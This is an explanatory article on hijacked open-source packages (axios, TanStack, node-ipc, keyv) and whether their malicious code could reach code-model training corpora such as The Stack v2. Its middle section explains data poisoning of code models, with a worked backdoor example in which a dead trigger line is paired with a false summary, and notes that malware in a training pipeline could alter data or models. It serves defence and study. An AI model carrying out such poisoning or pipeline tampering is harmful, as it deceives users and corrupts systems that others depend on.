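# Hijacked open-source packages and the poisoning of AI training data

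## What are package registries, source repositories and training corpora?

Most software contains far more code than its developers wrote. They build on open-source libraries, which are bundles of ready-made code that anyone may use and change, for common jobs such as fetching a web page or reading an image file. A library's developers write its code and keep the code's history in a source repository, usually on the website GitHub. Other people's computers download the finished library from a package registry, a public service that distributes published libraries, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Each numbered version that a project uploads to a registry is called a release. A maintainer account is one with the right to publish releases or change the repository.

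Language models learn to program from much the same open-source code that software developers use. AI developers collect and filter this code, along with ordinary text, to build a training corpus, the material on which a model trains. Like other software developers, they also install open-source libraries on their own machines. An attacker who steals a maintainer's account can publish malicious code under a trusted name. A model may then be trained on the code in this hijacked release, or a computer used to train the model may run it.

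### From a commit to an installation

The JavaScript library axios, which programs use to send requests over the web, shows the normal path and also what a departure from it looks like. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious axios releases on npm, and Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, set npm's records for the false release 1.14.1 beside those for the genuine 1.14.0. (A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that gives an outsider control of a machine.)

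A package starts with a commit, a change to some files that a developer records in the repository with a date, an author and an identifier. When the maintainers want to publish, they usually mark one commit with a tag, a label that carries the version number. They then build the package. For a small JavaScript library, this may only mean packing the files into a compressed archive with a manifest, package.json, which gives the package's name and version and lists the other packages it needs. npm's *About packages and modules* defines a package, roughly, as a folder containing a program and its package.json, or the archive of such a folder. Larger projects may also translate the source into an older dialect of JavaScript, combine many files into one, or compile parts of the code for a particular processor.

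Many projects automate publishing. Axios 1.14.0, for example, was uploaded by GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts on hosted computers. It used trusted publishing, in which the registry checks that an upload comes from an automated job the maintainers named beforehand, so nobody has to log in and there is no long-lived password to steal. The older method relies on a publishing token, a secret that lets a program publish without a person logging in, and axios still had one for its 0.x versions. A maintainer can also bypass the automation and publish directly. An attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published axios 1.14.1 this way.

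A user installs a package by typing a command such as "npm install axios". The npm program downloads the archive, unpacks it and fetches any other packages the manifest lists. It then runs, without asking, any script that a package's author has marked to run after installation. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes the same process for Python, from source tree to build to PyPI to the user's machine, though the last step differs. Python projects normally upload both a "wheel", which the installer only unpacks, and a source distribution, which may need to be built on the user's computer. If it does, the installer runs the build tool that the project has chosen. Installing a package can therefore run a stranger's code before anyone uses the library.

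### Dependencies, and how far one maintainer reaches

A dependency is a package that another piece of software needs in order to work. It is direct if the software's manifest names it, and indirect (or "transitive") if it is included because another dependency needs it. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, listed all the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten registries. The npm projects had an average of 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 indirect ones, while the PyPI projects averaged 4.2 and 6.1. The npm figures include tools that only a project's developers need, such as test programs, so an ordinary user installs fewer packages than these figures suggest.

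Developers tend not to know all of their indirect dependencies. In 2016, an 11-line npm package called left-pad was removed from the registry. This broke more than five thousand packages that relied on it indirectly, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017), and some of their maintainers had not known they depended on it. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) describes how the removal affected Meta's React, a toolkit for building web pages, which did not list left-pad in its own manifest but relied on it through other packages. The incident was an outage rather than an attack, but malicious code spreads through the same dependencies.

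*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) counted 1,566,434 packages on npm in September 2023, joined by 7,873,239 dependencies, or about five per package. Anyone who installs a package trusts all the people behind it, mostly without knowing their names. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) estimated that the average npm package relied, directly or indirectly, on code from 40 maintainers, and that more than 600 very popular packages relied on at least 100. These figures are old, and the number of maintainers a package relied on had almost doubled in the three years before the study.

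Axios is one of the most widely used packages on npm. Tafani-Dereeper reports that it has over 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. The number of computers involved is smaller, since an automated build system may download the same library many times a day, but one account can still reach a very large number of them.

Version ranges shorten the delay. A manifest rarely has to specify one exact release. The entry "^1.13.6" accepts any version from 1.13.6 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, so the malicious axios 1.14.1 qualified as soon as it was published, and a new installation could download it without anyone choosing to. The attacker also used a dependency inside the release itself. The axios source code was identical to that in 1.14.0, and the only meaningful change was a new line in the manifest naming a package the attacker had prepared, whose installation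 script fetched the trojan.

### Why the registry's copy and the repository's copy can differ

npm and PyPI do not build packages. They store the archive that a maintainer sends them, and, as Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, point out, they hold no authoritative record of how the maintainer made it. Debian, a free operating system, works the other way round: its own machines build each package from source code that its developers submit. With npm and PyPI, nothing in the basic arrangement forces the archive to match the repository.

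In the axios attack, for example, the malicious releases had no corresponding commit or tag on GitHub, whereas genuine releases have both, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. Even someone who carefully read the project's source on GitHub that night would have seen different files from those npm was distributing.

A package's release can differ from its source repository without any attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on rebuilding packages from source, discusses "phantom files", which appear in a release but not in its repository. Earlier work that *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites found that such discrepancies are common on PyPI and not necessarily malicious.

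Solarin and colleagues tested whether 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust and Ruby registries matched their source code. They looked for the commit behind each package's latest release, tried to rebuild the package from it and compared the result with the published archive, ignoring differences in timestamps, documentation and other material that does not execute. For npm packages without a signed record of their origin, they completed this process in 50.9% of cases, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched, or about 27% of the sample. The equivalent PyPI figures were 49.1% and 64.6%, or about 32%. Rust had the highest match rate, at 87.4% of completed rebuilds, partly because a Rust package's archive normally records the commit it came from.

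When the researchers traced mismatches to their causes, 61% of the causes they identified were routine: different versions of build tools or dependencies, files that the automated build had generated, and edits that it had made to the source. For example, the output of the Python package tidesurf changed because the original build used version 3.2.3 of a code-generating tool and the rebuild used 3.2.6. A reviewer who raised the alarm at every difference would spend most of their time on routine cases like this.

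Even finding the right repository can be hard. A PyPI page links to a repository only if the package's developer supplies one. *PyRadar* (2024) found 3,212 packages whose listed repository was a sample project for teaching people how to publish on PyPI, presumably because their developers had copied the template without changing the address. A provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build process produced a release, is a much more reliable link. *SoK* reports that npm introduced these attestations in 2023 and PyPI in late 2024. Solarin and colleagues found them on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

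A training corpus drawn from source repositories would contain different files for the same library than one drawn from package registries. The line that made axios 1.14.1 dangerous was in the registry's copy, so whether a language model was trained on it depends on which copy its corpus included.

### How code becomes training text

Corpora of code usually start from repositories. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names GitHub and the similar site GitLab as common sources. A crawler or an archive copies each repository as it stands on a particular day. Later changes to the repository do not alter this copy, which is called a snapshot.

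The raw collection is too large and untidy to use as it is. Its collectors typically discard files in unwanted formats, files under unsuitable licences, and files that look machine-generated, for example because their lines are extremely long. They also deduplicate the collection, which means removing identical or nearly identical files, because programmers constantly copy one another's code and a model gains little from repeated copies. The Stack v2, a large public corpus of code, went through similar filters. Commercial AI developers mostly keep their methods private.

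The remaining data goes into pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a language model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens, predicts the next one, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly according to how far off it was. Over a very large number of repetitions, it learns the grammar of programming languages and the habits of programmers, along with many of their mistakes. Fine-tuning is further training on fewer, more carefully chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or functions paired with descriptions of what they do. It turns a general text predictor into a model that follows instructions or does a particular job well.

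In pretraining a program is a string of characters and nothing else. Nobody installs it and no script starts. A file that would empty a developer's password store if it ran has no such effect as training text. (Some later stages of training do execute code, usually to check whether a model's own answer passes a test, and there the ordinary dangers of running software return.)

### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

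Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The best-studied result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or context, called the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so the backdoor is hard to notice in ordinary testing.

Wang and colleagues give an example from code summarisation, the task of describing in a sentence what a function does. A model learns this task from functions paired with the comments their programmers wrote above them. In the example, a function reverses a string of letters, and its comment describes it correctly. The poisoner adds a line that prints "Error" if 1 is less than 0, and replaces the comment with a false one that describes the function as loading training data safely from disk. A model trained on enough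 such pairs learns to associate the added line with the false description. It still summarises other functions properly, but when the line appears in a new function, it tends to produce the false description.

One is not less than zero, so a computer always skips the added instruction, and the function reverses strings as well as it did before. The poisoned function is harmless as software and affects only models trained on it.

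### Code that a model reads and code that a machine runs

By contrast, malware in a hijacked release starts doing damage when it runs. The axios trojan could list a victim's files and carry out its operator's commands, whether or not any of its code ever reached a language model.

On the reading route, malicious code enters a training corpus and a model learns from it. The code must be in a source when the collectors copy it, and it must get through their filters. It must also be common or distinctive enough among millions of other files to change the model's behavior. Any harm appears in the model's output, perhaps many months after the original attack.

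On the execution route, the malicious package runs on a machine in a training pipeline, meaning the computers, programs and stored data used to collect a corpus, train a model on it and save the result. Filters for training text don't apply, because the package is installed as software rather than collected as text. The code runs with its host process's permissions. It may copy passwords or the corpus itself, and in principle it could also rewrite training data, alter the training program or tamper with the saved model. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reserve "data poisoning" for attacks that change only the training data, and use "model poisoning" for attacks that change the training procedure. An attacker whose code runs inside the pipeline might be able to do either.

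The malicious axios releases were available for about three hours before npm removed them. Any machine that installed one in that time could have run the trojan within seconds, but a crawler gathering training data would have collected the releases only if it copied the registry's files during those same three hours.

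## How does an attacker publish malicious code through a maintainer's account?

An attacker can publish under a trusted name by using one maintainer's login or publishing token, or by running code inside the automated job that publishes for the maintainers. Neither method requires breaking into npm itself.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that follows hacking groups, has tracked a rise in these attacks over several years, including a series of large campaigns in 2025 and the first half of 2026. The best evidence on how the attackers got in comes from post-mortems by the maintainers of axios and of TanStack, a family of web libraries. Much of the other evidence comes from security companies, which often publish within hours of an attack and sell tools to detect them. Their figures frequently disagree.

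### Phishing: the qix account, September 2025

Josh Junon, known online as qix, maintains small utility packages that much JavaScript software depends on, including chalk, which colours text in a terminal, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. In September 2025 he received an email that appeared to come from npm and asked him to reset his two-factor authentication, the check (often a short code from a phone) that a site makes after the password. He later wrote that the email looked "very legitimate", in a post that Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack* reproduces. The email came from a lookalike domain, npmjs.help, and a fake site collected his login details.

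Two-factor authentication is meant to make a stolen password useless, but it gives much less protection when the victim also types the code into the attacker's page. The attacker can then enter both on the real site before the code expires.

The attacker began publishing at around 13:00 UTC on 8 September, according to fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, and BeyondMachines puts the discovery at 13:16. Junon learned of it from a security researcher, Charlie Eriksen, who told him on Bluesky that his account had been posting backdoored packages for an hour. By then Junon had lost access to the account and had to ask npm to restore it. Wiz (2025) dates his acknowledgement and the start of the clean-up to about 15:15, so the first malicious releases had probably been available for about two hours.

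The usual count is 18 packages, with more than 2.6 billion combined downloads a week (University of Calgary, 2025). Stiefel and Gile (2025), in *Major Supply Chain Attack Compromises Popular npm Packages Including chalk and debug*, count 25. More packages came to light the following day, including several from the database project DuckDB, which may explain part of the difference. A single installation can fetch several of the 18 packages, and each one adds to the download total, so the total overstates the number of installations.

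This code targeted visitors to websites. If developers built a site with one of the malicious releases, the code ran in each visitor's browser and could redirect a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker's address. For the attacker to earn anything, a developer had to install a release during those hours and publish the rebuilt site, and a visitor then had to make a payment. This must have happened rarely. *Post-Mortem*, on the personal blog sathishcodes, puts the attacker's takings at about five cents. The post is weak evidence for an exact sum, but Aikido, a security company that interviewed Junon, also describes the outcome as lucky.

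Junon wrote that the attack affected only his npm account. If so, the malicious code was in the registry's copies of the packages but never in their source repositories.

### An expired email domain: node-ipc, May 2026

A maintainer can also lose an account without clicking on anything. npm sends password reset links to the email address on file. If that address is on a company's domain and the company lets the domain lapse, anyone can register the domain, set up a mailbox and receive the link.

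This is probably how someone published three malicious releases of node-ipc, a library that lets programs on the same computer exchange messages. On 14 May 2026, an account called atiertant uploaded versions 12.0.1, 9.2.3 and 9.1.6 within a minute, starting at 14:25 UTC. In *node-ipc Compromised*, Carta (2026) found that atiertant was one of twelve accounts that could publish the package, but had never released a version of it and had published nothing for 1,476 days. The account's contact address was at atlantis-software.net, the domain of a software company that no longer seems to exist.

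Someone had re-registered that domain and configured it to receive mail. Carta dates this to 10 March, 65 days before the attack. Upwind, another security company, dates it to 7 May, as does the researcher Ian Ahl in a post that HEAL Security reproduces. Ahl adds that the old registration expired in January 2025. Both dates are consistent with a takeover by email but don't prove it. Carta says that nobody outside npm has seen a password reset, and that npm's logs could still reveal another cause, such as malware on the real maintainer's computer. Snyk's *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026) also treats the domain as a lead rather than proof.

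Likhith (2026), in *Active Supply Chain Attack*, suggests instead that someone may have made atiertant a maintainer specifically for this attack, but Carta's finding that the account had held its rights through four years of silence counts against that. SafeDep, in *Compromised node-ipc on npm*, considers a takeover more likely than an attack by the account's owner, because three near-simultaneous uploads with an identical payload look automated and bear no resemblance to the owner's earlier work. An insider has targeted the project's users before, however. In March 2022 its original author, whose account had not been stolen, deliberately added code aimed at users with Russian and Belarusian internet addresses, as a protest.

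The attacker's choice of version numbers increased the number of victims. The attacker published in both the 9.x and 12.x series, which reached projects whose version ranges accepted new releases in either, and 12.0.1 became the version that npm installs when a user doesn't specify one. Likhith found that the attacker had built the two 9.x releases from the structure of the 12.x package instead of modifying earlier 9.x code.

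SafeDep found 822,257 downloads of node-ipc in the preceding week on npm's counter, and OX Security's *node-ipc npm Package Breached, Spreading Infostealer Malware* gives 796,965 a week and about three million a month. Likhith's figure of over ten million a week is more than ten times as high and is probably a mistake.

The security company Socket's automated scanning flagged all three releases within three to four minutes of publication, based on the times in Socket's *node-ipc*. But the releases stayed available for about two hours, according to Semgrep's *Not Your IPC, but node-ipc* (2026).

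The malicious code in node-ipc ran when a program loaded the library, not when the library was installed, so tools that inspect only installation scripts would have missed it. It searched for more than a hundred kinds of file containing secrets, including keys for cloud services, the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers, database passwords, and the settings of AI coding assistants, which may also contain keys. It then sent the files out hidden in DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address. Firewalls usually let these queries through.

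It is hard to tell how many machines lost anything. The payload checked the location of its own file before doing any harm. Likhith concludes that 12.0.1 did nothing except on a target the attacker had chosen beforehand, whereas SafeDep interprets the check as a way to avoid analysis. Likhith also says that only 12.0.1 contained the check, which is hard to reconcile with the finding in the same article that the malicious file was identical in all three releases. Both companies advise anyone who installed any of the three to replace every password and key on the machine.

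None of this code was in the source repository, whose last commit was in August 2024. Carta found the repository's history untouched, and Wiz also reports that the attacker published the malware directly to npm.

### A stolen account and a changed address: axios, March 2026

The attacker who took over axios spent weeks deceiving its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes his post-mortem at length. About two weeks before the attack, somebody posing as the founder of a real company contacted him and invited him to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, channels full of plausible posts, and profiles, which he presumes were fake, of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers. He was then invited to a Microsoft Teams meeting where several people seemed to be present. There he saw a message that something on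 his system was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams, but it was a remote access trojan.

The attacker used their control of Saayman's computer to take his npm credentials. Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026) reports that they also changed the account's email to their own ProtonMail address, so that they would receive any password reset. In *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, published on the day of the attack, Willison (2026) suspected a leaked publishing token, but Saayman's own later account supersedes this.

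The attacker first published plain-crypto-js, the package that would deliver the trojan. About 18 hours later, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attacker published axios 1.14.1, followed at around 01:00 by 0.30.4 for projects still on the older series. Outsiders noticed at about the same time and reported the compromise on the project's GitHub page, but the attacker was also logged in to Saayman's GitHub account and was deleting their reports.

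A second maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, noticed the attack, but Saayman's account had higher permissions. According to Datadog Security Labs, DigitalBrainJS therefore could not revoke the account's access or stop the attacker from reversing any repairs. At 01:38 DigitalBrainJS publicly proposed marking the releases as unsafe, drew attention to the deleted reports, and contacted npm. npm removed both releases at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

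Estimates of axios's weekly downloads range from 40 million in Phoenix Security's headline to 300 million in Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. Willison gives 101 million, the same figure as Tafani-Dereeper. Techzine also attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group. In the passages that Solar Designer quotes, Saayman says more cautiously that the approach mimicked methods Google had documented for that group, which targets cryptocurrency firms.

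The trojan started during installation and then hid the signs that it had run. UNU warns that anyone who looked at the installed plain-crypto-js folder afterwards would have found a clean manifest with no installation script, so a normal-looking folder was no evidence that a machine had avoided infection.

Tenable found that the malicious axios releases had no corresponding commit on GitHub. The attacker could have made one, since they held a GitHub account with the highest permissions on the project, but uploading straight to npm was presumably quicker and left less for other maintainers to see.

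### Capturing the release process: TanStack, 11 May 2026

The attacker who hijacked TanStack's packages got their own code to run inside the release job and used the job's identity to publish. TanStack used trusted publishing, so there was no long-lived token to steal.

Tanner Linsley, TanStack's founder, published a post-mortem on the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* carries a copy. The attack depended on two ordinary features of GitHub. Anyone may make a personal copy of a public repository, called a fork, and anyone may propose that the original project adopt a change from a fork, which is called a pull request. Linsley's timeline runs as follows:

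1. On 10 May the attacker forked the repository of TanStack Router, gave the fork an unrelated name to make it hard to find, and committed a malicious file under the invented author name "claude".
2. At about 10:49 UTC on 11 May they opened a pull request that claimed to simplify part of the build. Most checks on a newcomer's pull request wait for a maintainer's approval. One job, which measured the size of the finished library, did not wait, and it built and ran whatever the pull request contained.
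3. The malicious file altered a cache, a store of downloaded packages that TanStack's automated jobs shared to save time. GitHub saved the altered cache at 11:29. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it.
4. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, and this started the official release job. The job loaded the altered cache, and the malware in it ran. It copied a short-lived publishing credential from the computer's memory and used this to upload packages to npm.

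Whoever wrote the size-measuring job meant it to have read-only permissions because it handled strangers' code, but GitHub's permission settings don't control whether a job can write to the cache.

The malware had broken the project's tests, so the release job skipped its own publishing step and finished as a failure. By then, npm had already accepted 42 uploads that appeared to come from TanStack's pipeline. A second accepted change set off the same sequence. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the attacker published 84 malicious releases, two for each of 42 packages. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) and InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) give the same numbers.

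TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack when an outside researcher posted a full description at about 19:50. Its maintainers then found that they couldn't delete most of the releases, because npm does not let a project withdraw a package that other packages depend on. From about 21:00 they marked the releases as deprecated, which warns users but still lets them install the packages, and waited for npm to act. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says that npm removed the files later that evening. It also says that the maintainers deprecated the releases within an hour of the attack, but Linsley's own timeline contradicts this.

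Linsley thinks the project was lucky, because an attacker who had kept the tests passing might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The attacker had also reused, word for word, a published script for reading credentials from memory that had appeared in another attack in March 2025, which helped researchers recognise it.

The post-mortem does not give the number of people who downloaded the malicious releases. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, gives 12.7 million weekly downloads for the best-known package, which is a rough upper limit on that package's downloads during the few hours the malicious releases were available.

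The malicious code remained in a fork of TanStack's repository, although the attacker removed it from the pull request within about twenty minutes. It never entered the main branch, which holds the official version of the project's code. But GitHub makes commits from a project's forks reachable through the original project's address, and the attacker exploited this in the hijacked releases. Their manifests listed a dependency at what looked like TanStack's own repository, followed by the identifier of a commit that existed only among the forks.

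### How a worm spreads from package to package

In the qix, node-ipc and axios attacks, the harm was limited to the packages the attacker had published. The TanStack payload, however, was a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim. After stealing a developer's npm credentials, it searched the registry for other packages that developer maintained and published new releases of them that contained a copy of itself.

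heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket ties the attack to a campaign calling itself "Mini Shai-Hulud", active since 29 April 2026, and suspects a group named TeamPCP. By the next day, according to NewMaxx, the wave had produced at least 373 malicious releases of 169 packages on npm and PyPI, among them packages of the AI company Mistral.

A larger outbreak began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a library for storing data as pairs of names and values. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer, Jared Wray. According to Cycode's reconstruction from public records, the attacker committed malicious code to keyv's main branch at 09:02 UTC, and a malicious keyv 6.0.0 appeared on npm at 09:35. Wray's related "cacheable" packages followed between 10:09 and 10:14.

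In this case, the attacker added the malicious code to the source repository, then let the project's own automation build and publish it, as OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) records. In its report on the outbreak, Datadog Security Labs found similar commits in two more of Wray's repositories and noted that the commit in keyv had since disappeared from GitHub.

The worm then spread without further work by the attacker. When a developer or a build server installed one of the poisoned releases, npm ran a script before the installation finished, and the script collected whatever credentials it could find. If these included an npm token, the worm could add itself to every other package the token's owner could publish, as Elastic Security Labs explains. Everyone who installed those packages was then exposed too.

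*NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* (Raj, 2026) traces the worm's spread into packages belonging to established companies, including the software firms ServiceTitan and Qlik. In most cases the stolen token had probably come from an automated build machine that had installed a poisoned dependency. Raj says the companies' own systems were not compromised, although a build machine whose token was stolen is arguably one of those systems. These later releases typically went directly to npm with a stolen token, so most of them probably had no counterpart in a source repository.

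ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes, depends on two of Wray's packages, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, so many projects install them indirectly. Raj puts the first wave of packages at about 515 million downloads a week.

There is no agreed total for the outbreak. Raj verified 1,136 malicious releases of 384 packages by the evening of 4 August (UTC) and called this a minimum. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) collected other companies' counts from the same day. Wiz (2026) gave a figure for packages only, and CSA Singapore, the country's cybersecurity agency, gave one for releases only in *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026).

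| Count | Packages | Malicious releases |
|---|---|---|
| Raj | 384 | 1,136 |
| SafeDep, verified, in The Hacker News | 79 | 353 |
| SafeDep, wider monitoring, in The Hacker News | 353 | 442 |
| Aikido, in The Hacker News | 868 | 1,381 |
| Wiz | over 400 | not given |
| CSA Singapore | not given | over 1,300 |

The counts differ partly because the worm was still publishing while npm and the maintainers were withdrawing its releases, and partly because some counts are of releases and others are of packages. The worm often published the same package repeatedly, and Raj lists fifteen malicious releases of one HubSync package, so a count of releases can be several times a count of packages. Raj's figures are the most useful of these because they come with a list of affected versions. The Hacker News could not reproduce the two broader totals, SafeDep's 442 and Aikido's 1,381, from any complete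 public list.

Security staff who find a stolen token usually revoke it at once. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warns that revoking the token armed this worm's payload, and Cycode advises victims to disable the malware on the machine before they replace any credentials. Several of the poisoned releases had gone from npm by the time Raj wrote, but removing a release from the registry does not remove it from computers that have already installed it.

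### What the hijackers were after

When a payload runs determines whose secrets it can reach. The axios, TanStack and keyv payloads ran at installation, which exposed developers' computers and build servers. Code that runs on import, as in node-ipc, can also reach the servers that run the finished program. The qix payload needed a browser and targeted ordinary web users.

All of these attacks except the attempt to redirect payments gave the attacker credentials or the means to steal them. An attacker can use a cloud key to read a company's data or run up charges on its account, and an npm token to hijack more packages. Build servers are especially valuable targets because they often hold credentials for publishing software and for managing the computers it runs on.

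Stolen access can also lead to extortion. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, reports that the TanStack attack reached it on 11 May and led to a ransom incident. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

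## Can code from a hijacked release enter a training corpus?

Hijacked code can enter a training corpus, but most of it never does. The attackers who hijacked chalk, node-ipc and axios changed only npm's copies of those packages, while the builders of large code corpora mostly copy from GitHub. Hijacked code reaches such a corpus if the attacker also commits it to a source repository, as happened with keyv, or if somebody else copies it from the registry to a place that corpus builders collect from.

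The best-documented corpus is The Stack v2. BigCode, an open collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built it to train the StarCoder2 models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) describes each step of its construction in enough detail to trace a malicious file through the process. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* lists Nvidia and JetBrains among the companies that trained models on earlier versions of The Stack. The collection described in *Common Corpus* (2025) takes its code from the first two versions, so a file that enters one corpus can carry over into later ones.

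### What The Stack v2 copies from GitHub

BigCode took its source code from the 6 September 2023 version of the Software Heritage archive rather than crawling GitHub itself. Software Heritage is a non-profit organisation that periodically visits public repositories and saves what it finds. For each GitHub repository, BigCode used only the latest commit on the main branch of the most recently crawled copy.

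Malicious code in a fork, like the file the TanStack attacker prepared, could still qualify for a training corpus, because a fork is a repository with its own main branch. The attacker's pull request was less likely to be included. The Stack v2 has a separate collection of pull requests, but BigCode dropped any that nobody had approved or merged, and the attacker emptied and closed this one within minutes.

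### Which filters would stop a malicious file

BigCode designed most of its filters to remove poor training material, but several would also remove malware, because attackers often disguise payloads in ways that make them look like data files or machine-generated code.

| Step in The Stack v2 | What it removes | Likely effect on hijacked code |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check | Files under commercial or copyleft licences | Small, since permissively licensed and unlicensed files both pass |
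| Line limits | Files with lines averaging over 100 characters, or any line over 1,000; looser limits for JSON, HTML and some other formats | Removes payloads squeezed onto one long line |
| Generated-file check | Files that a classifier or a note in the first five lines marks as generated | Should remove most npm packages that a project has committed in their usual folder |
| Encoded-data check | Files with an encoded string over 1,024 characters, or made up mostly of such strings | Removes payloads stored in encoded form |
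| Near-deduplication | All but one of each group of similar files | Depends on which file in the group comes from the most popular repository |
| Malware scan | Files that match a known signature | Removes malware that analysts have already catalogued |
| Downsampling | JavaScript beyond 200 GB, from 277 GB | Removes over a quarter of JavaScript by volume, malicious or not |

A short, readable payload would pass the first four. A thirty-line script that reads the passwords on a machine and sends them to a server looks much like any other script.

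The line the attacker added to axios's manifest, package.json, would have been especially hard to filter out. BigCode exempted JSON files from its ordinary line limits and discarded them for length only if they exceeded 512 lines. It also listed package.json among the configuration files to keep in the smaller version of the training set. But a model would have learned very little from that manifest, even if somebody had committed it to GitHub and it had survived filtering, because it contained none of the trojan's code.

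Near-deduplication can help or hinder the attacker. BigCode's software broke each file into overlapping runs of five words or symbols and compared the sets of runs. The Jaccard similarity of two files is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either, and files with a similarity of at least 0.7 counted as near-duplicates. If a genuine file has *n* distinct runs and an attacker adds a payload with *m* new ones, the similarity between the clean and hijacked files is about *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is at least 0.7 when *m* is no more than 3*n*/7. A payload of up to about 43% of the genuine file's length therefore leaves the two files as near-duplicates, and the corpus keeps only one of them.

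From each group of near-duplicate files, BigCode kept the one whose repository had the most stars and forks, which are rough measures of popularity on GitHub. It broke ties by the latest commit date. If a hobby project had copied a hijacked file, the clean version in the official repository would normally replace it. But if the attacker had committed the payload to the official repository and the snapshot included it, BigCode would keep the hijacked version and discard clean copies from other repositories.

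A larger payload, or one in a separate file, has no clean near-duplicate that deduplication could keep in its place. Deduplication therefore keeps one copy of the payload, however many times a worm has republished it, so it would appear in training data far less often than npm's download figures might suggest.

### What the malware scan found

BigCode scanned the source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and added signatures from SaneSecurity. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. A signature is a pattern from already analysed malware, so scanning works best on old and widely known malware. The added signatures dated from 16 November 2023, ten weeks after the archive's version date, so analysts would have had time to add patterns for an attack from that summer. BigCode left out the signatures most likely to raise false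 alarms.

The most common match, found in 11,876 files, was a signature for malicious VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. There were 10,210 potentially malicious JavaScript files. Lozhkov and colleagues do not trace any of the matches to hijacked packages, and the names of the ten most common signatures refer to generic malicious scripts and spam.

The 0.009% share covers only the malware that the signatures recognised, and the true share was probably higher. *SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) searched GitHub with 137 malware-related keywords and used a trained classifier to identify 7,504 repositories that held malware source code, with an estimated precision of 89%. In *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*, Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil later had an expert verify 100 of these repositories, which together held 3,314 source files. At that rate,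 all 7,504 would hold about 250,000 files, four times as many as BigCode's scan removed.

This comparison is loose because much of the code in a malware repository is harmless helper code, some of the repositories had disappeared before 2023, and others may have had licences that BigCode excluded. Even so, a good deal of malware probably got through. Hardly any of it would have come from hijacked packages, because people who publish malware source code on GitHub mostly publish complete programs such as keyloggers and ransomware.

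Other corpora may have had less scanning. BigCode's *The Stack* reports that version 1.2 of the first corpus excludes an initial set of files flagged as malicious, but warns that the set was not exhaustive. *UltraData-Code* (2026) does not include malware scanning in its list of the cleaning steps that existing code corpora combine.

### The Stack v3

Hugging Face released a successor, The Stack v3, in 2026. This time the company crawled GitHub directly and downloaded one copy of each repository's default branch, without the commit history. The crawl finished on 7 August 2025 and covered 224 million repositories. The training version holds about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million of them.

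The crawler skipped forks with fewer than five stars, so an obscure fork like the TanStack attacker's would almost certainly have stayed out. Most of the filters come from The Stack v2, with small adjustments. The published description lists no malware scan and warns that the data may contain malicious code. But it also says that the rest of the process follows v2's methods, so Hugging Face may have run a scan without listing it.

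The first of the attacks on qix, node-ipc, axios, TanStack and keyv took place in September 2025, a month after the crawl ended, so neither version of the corpus can contain code from them. But the attacks show how hijacked code might reach the next corpus, or one that another developer collected later.

Newer models also draw on several corpora. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that the code in that model's training data came partly from the developers' own crawl of GitHub and partly from existing datasets, including one from Nvidia. Nvidia had filtered its set of real-world code by licence, removed exact and approximate duplicates, and filtered out low-quality files. Each source has its own snapshot date, so a malicious file that one crawl missed may be in another.

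### How long the code has to stay visible

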